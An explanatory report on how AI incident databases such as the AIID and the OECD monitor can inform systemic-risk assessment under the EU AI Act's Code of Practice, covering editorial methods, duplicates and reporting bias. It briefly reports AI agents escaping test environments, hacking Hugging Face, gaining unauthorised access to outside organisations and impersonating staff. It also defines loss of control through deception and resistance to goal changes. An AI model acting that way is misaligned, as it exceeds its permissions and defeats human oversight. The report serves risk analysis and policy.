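# AI incident databases as evidence for identifying systemic risks of general-purpose AI models

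## Incident databases and the EU rules on systemic risk

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Most records are based on news articles. The idea comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators have for decades shared accounts of crashes and near-crashes so that other operators can avoid similar ones.

Three databases come up most often in research and policy. The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and is run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide how to handle it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to find events in news from around the world. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation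 Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that covers public disputes about AI as well as harms. In this field, a report is one article or document, and a record is the database entry that groups all the reports on one event. One driverless car crash may therefore produce fifty reports but only one record.

An incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, though databases define the term differently. The OECD uses the word hazard for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's AI Act has a narrower legal category, the serious incident, which covers deaths and serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Suppose a hospital's AI system proposes ten times the right dose of a drug. If the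 patient dies, the event is a serious incident. If a nurse notices in time, the OECD would class the event as a hazard, and under the EU's code of practice it would be a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not.

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the Code) on 10 July 2025 for companies that make these models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists incident databases among the sources a company may search when identifying its models' systemic risks.

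### Systemic risk in the AI Act

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models. According to a summary by CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

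The Code's drafters had about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. As examples, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in mid-2025. They also warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale along the value chain (the firms and users through which a model reaches the public). The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) defines high-impact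 capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code breaks this definition into three essential characteristics: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the Union market, and the potential for that impact to propagate at scale. Six further characteristics support classifying a risk as systemic but are not decisive. They are that the risk grows with the model's capability, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, and allows a few actors to do disproportionate damage.

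A serious, well-documented harm can still fail this test. A man who uses an old face-swapping app to put a colleague into a pornographic video does real damage, and a database may rightly record it, but the app is far less capable than frontier AI and the case alone does not show a systemic risk. The frontier also moves, and a capability that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary by the end of 2026. A record of harm from a 2024 model is therefore relevant to current systemic risks only if there is reason to think that the same mechanism causes worse or more widespread harm in stronger models.

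Appendix 1.1 is broader. It lists five types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and many examples that signatories will draw upon, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Incident databases do include events of these kinds. Whether such a risk counts as systemic depends largely on how strictly a provider reads "specific to". The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting favoured a strict reading, and their statement urged the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

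Four risks skip this selection altogether. Appendix 1.4 calls them specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for a malicious actor to design, acquire or release.
- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible origins include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
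- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Every signatory must treat these four as systemic risks, whatever the databases contain. Biological weapons stay on the list even if a search finds no biological attack, and records of cyberattacks don't change the list because cyber offence is already on it. At this stage, incident data can add only other risks, such as a threat to public mental health from companion chatbots.

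### Signatories and enforcement

The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following it, while others must do so another way. CSET describes the advantage of signing as a "presumption of conformity". That is stronger than the Code's own wording, under which adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 28 are small firms with no model near the frontier, so that chapter has little practical effect on them. The list does not include Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

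The legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed parts of the Act, but the only postponed rules listed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) are those for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

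The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Two incidents from that summer became the first test of the new powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking the companies themselves how many incidents had happened,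 where the EU was affected and how they had changed their risk assessment.

According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal proceedings may follow in December 2026 or January 2027. In the same article, dated 6 December, the Commission said that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The outcome is hard to predict because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

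### Where incident data enters the Code

In a full risk assessment, a signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and mitigates them if they are not. Incident data can be used at several points in this process.

The main measure is Measure 3.1, which covers model-independent information. Samwald and colleagues define this as information that is not tied to a specific model but can inform risk assessment across several models. Signatories gather it "using methods such as" web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, the analysis of historical incident data and incident databases (point 5), forecasts of general trends, expert interviews, and consultation of lay people. The words "such as" make the list illustrative, so a company that reads the literature and interviews experts may satisfy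 the measure without consulting an incident database, as long as the breadth and depth of its search suit the risk in question.

Under Measure 2.1, each signatory compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It must take into account model-independent information, what it knows about its own and similar models (including serious incidents and near misses), and any relevant information from the AI Office and certain expert bodies. It then examines the nature and sources of the listed risks and decides which are systemic. The process is slightly circular, because Measure 3.1 concerns information relevant to a risk the signatory has already identified, while Measure 2.1 calls for the same information before identification is complete. In practice a signatory will have to go through these steps more than once, and the Code allows parts of the analysis to overlap and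 recur.

Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, taking into account at least the information they gathered while identifying and analysing risks and tracking serious incidents. The estimate can be, for example, a score such as "moderate", a matrix entry that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

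Under Measure 9.1, signatories review outside sources for another purpose, to find serious incidents involving their own models. The measure's examples of such sources include incident databases, police reports, media reports, social media posts and research papers. A company can learn from a database that someone died after long conversations with a chatbot built on its model, an event it has to investigate and perhaps report to the AI Office.

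Serious incidents and near misses are among the grounds for updating the Model Report, in which a provider explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. They can also prompt a new assessment of the provider's overall safety framework. In both cases, events involving similar models count too, so a database record about a competitor's product may oblige a provider to revisit its own report or framework.

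These measures set no standard for the search itself. The Code does not specify which databases to consult, what period to cover, how to treat duplicates or how to allow for events that never reached a database. Model evaluations, by contrast, must be at least state of the art and meet a quality standard that includes validity and reproducibility. The Model Report must contain all relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Risk modelling and risk estimation must also use methods that are at least state of the art. The gathering of incident data only has to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

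A provider must describe in the Model Report how it identified its risks, but not in enough detail for someone else to repeat a database search. Two signatories could therefore search the same database for the same risk, get different counts, and both comply. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because providers publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit for reducing public scrutiny.

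### Listing a risk, writing a scenario, estimating a probability

Behind these measures lie three uses of incident data, and they need evidence of different strength.

Adding a risk to the list requires the least evidence. The list is for risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, and one well-documented incident may be enough to show that a kind of harm is possible. A single incident cannot show that the harm would spread at scale or that it depends on frontier capabilities, so the provider has to argue those points from what it knows about the model and its use. A risk can also be listed without any incident. In the recitals, the signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data is missing or poor, and accept that they should extrapolate trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

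To build a scenario from a past event, an analyst must know who used which model for what, which safeguards failed, what the model contributed and how the harm spread from there. The Code defines a scenario loosely, as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise, and the number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be appropriate. Measure 9.2 is a better guide to the information required. For a serious incident, signatories document the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis that covers the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. A newspaper article seldom contains this much causal detail. The number of records matters little for this purpose, and one thoroughly investigated near miss can be more useful than a hundred one-paragraph records of the same kind of event.

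Estimating a probability is the most demanding use of an incident database, because it requires more than a count of records. The analyst also needs the exposure (the amount of use, or the number of people or systems, through which the harm could occur) and the reporting probability (the chance that an event, once it has happened, is recorded). If a database has 20 records of some harm in one year and 40 in the next, the analyst can't tell from the records alone whether each use of AI became twice as dangerous, people used AI twice as much at the same danger per use, or journalists started to cover cases they used to ignore.

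The least demanding use of incident data is to show that a risk belongs on the list, but the four specified risks are already on it. For these risks, incident data can help only with developing scenarios and estimating probabilities, and the most important outcomes are catastrophes with few or no precedents.

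## How the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor make their records

People write the AIID's records and software generates AIM's, but both follow much the same sequence. An editor or a language model decides whether each incoming report describes an incident, reports on the same event are grouped, and the record is given a date, a summary and labels before it appears online. Errors and arbitrary choices can enter at every step, and these differ between the two databases.

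### Origins of the AIID

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of slides by McGregor, who launched the database and now directs it. It was modeled on the aviation industry, which US law requires to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. AI companies had no such duty, so the founders had to rely on events that the popular or research press had covered. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents" only.

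Two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, supplied the AI Incident Database's first lists of links. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, took keywords from these lists, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. Yoon left out hypothetical cases, academic cases and cases without real harm. According to early posts on the database's *Blog*, the public version opened in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative later took it over.

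The AI Incident Database (AIID) took a second model from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each known software flaw its own number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The AIID likewise numbers each incident. Aviation has settled definitions of what operators must report, but experts still disagree about what counts as AI, so the AIID uses criteria that its editors extend as new kinds of cases come up.

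### From submission to record in the AIID

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones. Most were news articles, and the rest included academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Most contributors happen to read about an incident and send in the article. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to follow news in other languages.

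Although the AI Incident Database has many contributors, its contents largely reflect what one person has read and searched for. Its *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents, well over half of all submissions. The next named contributor, the former data editor Khoa Lam, has 417 reports.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version appeared on 1 October, contains the current rules. An editor first enters the source's full, unedited text as a report, then creates or updates an incident record. To establish a new incident, editors prefer a public primary document such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, followed by independent journalism with clear sourcing. They accept a social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate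 it.

Five questions decide whether a case qualifies as an incident:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source adequately support the essential facts?

The editors' third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the only or main cause. If a company's AI project leaks employee data because of ordinary weak access controls, the case fails because AI was the project's purpose but did not cause the leak. If a lawyer files a brief with court decisions that a chatbot invented, the case passes, but it would usually fail if the lawyer had noticed the error in a private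 draft.

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify, because its safeguard worked as designed.

Editors file risks without a qualifying event as "issues", a category similar to the OECD's hazards. Lam (2022), with two colleagues from the project, proposed the category after a backlog of such cases had built up in the review queue. Failed benchmarks, laboratory demonstrations and proof-of-concept attacks are normally filed as issues. Much of what is known about dangerous capabilities comes from tests, so a search for systemic risks that covers only incidents will miss most of these tests. A test can still become an incident if it affects outsiders. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case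 in which AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff while a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, was evaluating them.

Before creating a record, an editor checks whether the incident already has one. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation months later, the regulator's notice becomes another report in the same record. The same applies to lawsuits, recalls and apologies. A separate event may count as a "variant" of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

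Editors have more discretion over coordinated campaigns. They can make one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single video within it, provided the video is independently documented and useful to find separately. Some overlap is therefore intentional. Each record adds one to the total, although the amount of harm varies between records. One record from 2026 concerns scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to demand a vet's fee from a couple in Florida. Another concerns Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

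The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. Four fields list the system's developer, its deployer, the people or institutions harmed, and the systems involved. Editors are not allowed to guess the developer from a text's style or a product's market share, and where the source names no product they use a general label such as "large language models". This rule prevents false accusations, but a provider searching for its own model will not find cases in which nobody publicly identified the model. Outside projects add further labels. For example, MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify AIID reports. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight such models with expert reviewers.

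After publication, editors add new sources to records, change labels when a developer becomes known, and reclassify or remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. They also merge duplicate names, so a company's incident count can change without a new incident. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to note the date of the database copy they use.

### Four editorial problems

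The present rules are partly a response to difficulties that the editors described two years earlier. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents and found four recurring problems.

Some incidents are hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and the harm had no obvious end, since some children went into foster care. Editors also had to choose between one record for the scandal and one for each family.

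Editors also had difficulty with repeated incidents. The same driver-assistance system may be involved in a dozen crashes, and public reports often lack the technical details needed to tell the causes apart. The problem is larger with chatbots, because even a small error rate can affect thousands of a popular model's millions of users, and editors cannot write a record for each case.

Some harms affect society but have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the election result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on political debate could be serious.

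Editors often lacked basic facts, such as the model involved, the number of people affected, or whether the harm would have happened anyway. Paeth and colleagues expected some of this uncertainty to persist even if reporting became mandatory, because companies do not always keep adequate logs and customers modify the systems they buy.

The 2026 guide deals with the first two problems mainly through conventions. Editors date an incident by the harmful event or, in a continuing case, by the first known harm. If neither date is known, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. The rules on variants and campaigns help with repetition. For missing facts, the guide can only offer editors ways to express doubt, through cautious wording and short notes on disputed decisions.

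The rules on harm to society seem to have become stricter. In 2024 the editors chose to include such harms as incidents, while acknowledging that they were hard to compare with others. Under the 2026 guide, a source that shows only a general risk or a statistical disparity, without identifiable events, counts as an issue rather than an incident. This makes the incident records cleaner, but a gradual effect on millions of people, which may well be a systemic risk, could be left out of them because no one can identify a particular event.

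### Growth, staff and money

The AIID has more than doubled in size since the 2024 review. Editors number incidents as they add them, so the numbers give a fair idea of the pace, though the highest number slightly exceeds the count of active records because some duplicates are later retired. *AI Incident Roundup* gave the numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and for the following three months (Atherton, 2026). The May to July edition (Atherton, 2026) ended with Incident 1618, and by mid-November the newest was Incident 1828.

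| Period | Incident numbers | New numbers | Approximate monthly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

The AI Incident Database's About page lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. McGregor is also the executive director and works on several other projects, while Atherton teaches at Georgetown University. The Digital Safety Research Institute, a partner since 2024, provides engineers and other support. According to the same page, groups at CSET and the University of California, Irvine have collected large numbers of incidents that have not yet been entered. The database can therefore lack known cases because nobody has had time to process them.

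The AIID also has a tight budget, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). Its hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic exceeded the servers' free capacity. In the previous month, users had downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database. McGregor doubts that philanthropy is suited to routine maintenance and wants sponsorship from firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. The money would pay for work that includes entering and labelling new incidents. Sponsors' benefits would include direct input into the database's development, which could eventually influence what the editors prioritise.

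### The Kosovo cluster and the lag between event and record

Because the database has so few editors, a single research project can change its composition. The batch from May to July 2026 includes at least 15 records about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Fourteen of them are among the batch's 25 records in Atherton's group for political influence operations. These counts alone could give a misleading picture of how common AI-generated political deception is in Kosovo compared with other countries.

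The explanation is Atherton's method. Reports about manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to look more closely at the local press and then work backwards through older coverage. He wanted to know what the record would look like if it included incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. The resulting records date from August 2025 to May 2026. Some are so closely related that a different editor might have treated them as one campaign. For example, one record concerns videos in which supposed voters from the diaspora arrive at an airport to support the politician Albin Kurti, and another concerns similar videos of voters who oppose him.

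Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country, at a company or in a given three-month period. The clusters partly depend on what the editors were researching at the time. The search was still worthwhile because it preserved incidents that the international press had largely missed. It also suggests that similar searches elsewhere would find more, although nobody can know how many without doing them.

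Many other records in the batch arrived late. More than a third of the first 120 or so have an incident date before 2026. These include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after a facial recognition system produced a false lead, and the failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people in February 2023. Because of this lag, the count for a recent year is too low until the editors catch up, and totals for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data warns users of its AIID-based chart in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

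### How AIM selects and groups news

AIM does not depend on contributors or on an editor's reading. Its source is Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. AIM retrieves the clusters with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps that have followed since November 2024:

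1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the summary of each cluster and removes those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label wins. If a cluster starts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
3. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and labels such as country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system selects by each outlet's rank in its own country.
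4. The system compares the new summary with those already in AIM and picks the ten most similar. The o3-mini model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new record.

This description dates from September 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. At least the method's categories have changed. Explanations accompanying records in September 2026 also mention "complementary information", for updates and responses, and "beneficial use".

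The OECD's published method does not include human review of records. The OECD does not independently verify the information and warns that it may contain errors and omissions. The software writes each summary once, when the record enters AIM, so the summary is not automatically corrected when new facts emerge. If a company first blames an AI system for an accident and investigators later find a human cause, the original summary may remain unchanged.

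Mengesha and colleagues report that the OECD's monitor, AIM, held 14,530 records by spring 2026, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. On 18 September its list showed about 17,048, an increase of somewhat under 20 records a day. That rate falls between the two daily averages on AIM's methodology page, which gives about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

### The change of method in November 2024

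Before November 2024, AIM used an older kind of machine learning, which the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes. A text classifier took a sentence that mentioned two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system, and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. Event Registry trained the classifier on 766 examples of incidents and 996 deliberately similar sentences that were not about incidents.

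In tests, 89% of the sentences that the classifier flagged described an incident, and it flagged 90% of all the sentences that did. It was much worse at labelling the type of harm, which it got right in only 57% of cases. The description of the newer method gives no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the language models make fewer mistakes. The models probably handle context better than a classifier that works on single sentences, but the OECD would have to publish test results to show by how much.

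The newer system also uses a different definition of an incident. It follows the OECD's definitions of May 2024, under which an incident requires actual harm, whereas the older system included deviations from expected performance that might compromise trust in an AI system. In September 2025 the OECD was still re-annotating its older records with the newer method. Until it finishes, a count that spans November 2024 combines two methods, and part of any jump or fall at that point may come from the change in method.

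### Duplicates and composite stories

AIM processes events that are one to four days old and adds new articles to them during this period. This works well for a crash or a cyberattack that gets most of its coverage in the first week. The OECD acknowledges that articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event. Suppose a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the parents sue six months later, and the company settles after another year. The AIID should have one record with reports from all three stages, while AIM may have three, each with the death in its summary.

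Duplicates can also arise within the four days. Two records from 10 and 11 September 2026 concern Anthropic's disclosure that hostile groups had misused its models, and both mention users in Yemen and work on weapons. They appear to come from the same announcement, but the comparison of summaries did not combine them, perhaps because the articles behind one record emphasised the company's countermeasures and those behind the other emphasised the attackers.

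The opposite error is a composite story, in which one record combines several events or describes a general pattern. A record dated 4 September is titled "OpenAI AI Agents Cause Security Breach and Copyright Lawsuit". It combines the July attack on Hugging Face with an unrelated lawsuit over news articles in training data. The record's explanation of why this is an incident covers only the agents' unauthorised posts on other websites, not the attack or the lawsuit. An analyst counting security breaches by month would put the attack in September, and might already have counted it in July.

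Some AIM records cover discussion of possible harm rather than an event. In September 2026 the hazards included a speech by the head of the Australian bank ANZ about the dangers of AI, and a debate between a blockchain developer and an investor about whether AI could cause the price of Bitcoin to collapse. The model classified both as plausible hazards because they concern future harm. The AIID's editors would normally leave out such forecasts or file them as issues. Other hazards in the same list are close to real harm, such as a 15-year-old in Argentina using ChatGPT to plan a possible school attack before police intervened. A total of 5,312 hazards therefore cannot be used as a count of near misses.

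Duplicates and composite stories can greatly inflate a count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching records. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, three individual cases remained. This topic is probably an extreme example, because lawsuits and commentary kept the same few deaths in the news for months. The ratio of records to cases may be much lower for topics such as warehouse accidents. The AIID had the same problem on a smaller scale. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories.

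### Judgment and detail against breadth and speed

The two databases handled a fraud case from Taiwan differently. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei announced the indictment of 57 people over a romance scam that had allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 victims. AIM has a record with that date, while the AIID added the case in mid-November as Incident 1824. According to the prosecutors, the scheme had started in 2022. Under the AIID's rules, the incident should be dated to the first known harm, but in AIM it looks like an event of September 2026.

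AIM is better than the AIID for spotting new kinds of harm quickly. It covers far more news than two editors can read, and in spring 2026 it had more than six times as many incidents as the AIID, even without counting its hazards. Some of that difference comes from duplicates, though no one has measured how much across the whole database. A provider compiling a list of possible risks can tolerate duplicates, since they add little more than reading time.

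The AIID is more useful than AIM for reconstructing what happened. An editor has checked that there was a specific event and that AI probably made a difference, and the record may include a court filing or a company's own account along with several news reports. Editors can also decide to search where coverage is thin, as Atherton did in Kosovo. AIM cannot do this because it takes whatever Event Registry supplies during the four-day window. However, AIM applies the same procedure every day, while the AIID's coverage depends on the interests and free time of a few people.

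Users can download the complete AIID, but AIM limits downloads to 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to search by separate date ranges and combine the results. Having to do this makes a large AIM search harder to repeat. Searches of either database also need to be dated, because records change or arrive late.

Using the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor together helps less than one would expect from their different methods. Mengesha and colleagues think the two share many of the same sources, since both depend on what journalists publish. Two records of the same event may therefore rest on the same newspaper article, and an event that no journalist covered will probably be missing from both.

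## Which harms get recorded and which do not

Before a harm becomes a database record, somebody has to notice it and connect it with AI, evidence has to survive, the press has to cover it, and an editor or a news feed has to find the story. Some harms meet these conditions far more easily than others, so the databases are not a random sample of AI harms.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

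Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. An event can drop out at any of them:

1. Detection: someone must be able to notice the harm. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. Each applicant sees one refusal, and nobody sees the pattern.
2. Attribution: someone must recognise AI's part in the harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, mention a caller who tricked two Canadians with a synthetic copy of their son's voice. If the couple had never suspected software, the police would have had an ordinary phone fraud on file.
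3. Recording: evidence must exist and survive. Richards and colleagues also describe a New Jersey high school where AI-generated nude images of pupils circulated in private group chats in 2023. The police never recovered the images. The case became widely known because parents and one of the girls campaigned in public, and a quieter case might have left no trace.
4. Disclosure: whoever holds the evidence must pass it on. According to AIID Incident 1375, OpenAI allegedly did not alert Canadian police to violent ChatGPT conversations that it had flagged before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. Without the shooting, the conversations would probably have stayed in the company's files.
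5. Capture: the database must pick up the report. In a video from December 2023, the footballer Luka Modrić seemed to endorse something called Immediate Matrix. It entered the AIID more than two years later, after Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans.
6. Scope: the event must fit the database's definition. AIAAIC has an entry on scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, point out that this case does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

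### How the losses multiply

An event must pass all six filters to be reported, so its probability of being reported is the product of its probabilities of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases "compound multiplicatively", but they do not estimate these probabilities.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. If the six filters are independent, an event with a 0.9 chance of passing each one is recorded 53% of the time (0.9⁶), while an event with a 0.4 chance at each is recorded only 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). The first event is a little over twice as likely to pass any single filter, but about 130 times as likely to pass all six. If 1,000 events of each kind happened, the database would hold about 531 records of the first kind and four of the second, and a reader could easily conclude that the second kind hardly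 ever happens. A single filter that an event rarely passes can have a similar effect. An event with a 0.9 chance at five filters and a 0.05 chance at the sixth is recorded about 3% of the time.

The filters between a harm and a database record are correlated. A wealthy, English-speaking victim is more likely to notice a harm, keep the evidence and interest a journalist. Suppose there are six filters, and half of all events have a 0.9 chance of passing each one while the other half have a 0.4 chance. Multiplying the average chance of 0.65 across all six suggests that 7.5% of events become records. In fact about 27% do, and nearly all of those come from the more visible half. To correct for missing records, an analyst therefore needs a separate reporting rate for each kind of harm instead of one average rate.

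Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching records. The estimate is based on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to the estimated number of US chatbot users and multiplied the result by the proportion of undesirable answers in OpenAI's tests.

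The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. It is also probably too high, because OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations. But even if it is a hundred times too high, there were more than 3,000 such conversations for every record. Most took place in private and, as far as anyone knows, did not end in physical injury, so outsiders had little chance of learning about them.

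### What journalists find newsworthy

Richards and colleagues argue that incidents in the press tend to be surprising or controversial, and that harms nobody has yet investigated or put into words are likely to be missing. What counts as newsworthy also changes over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), which three business students wrote for the AIID's own blog, examined this change. It grouped the database's reports from 1996 to 2024 by similarity of text and compared the groups from different years.

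The few reports from 2015 and 2016 were mainly about robots, self-driving cars, and racism and sexism in search results. After 2018, coverage of robots fell considerably while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. By 2019, the focus had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI increased sharply in 2023.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline in robot stories to a change in journalists' interests. That is plausible, but robots may also have caused fewer accidents, and the clusters can't rule this out. Data collection further complicates the trends. They attribute a dip in reports in 2022 to how the AI Incident Database (AIID) collected data, not to a real decline in incidents. The OECD found similar shifts in coverage in its own monitor. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the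 coverage into 14 themes, some of which gained share while others declined or came and went.

The number of articles the AIID holds about an event is a poor measure of public interest in it. The number ranges from 1 to 58, and often a single person has submitted most of the articles. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that the search for articles ends when new ones add nothing interesting or when time runs out.

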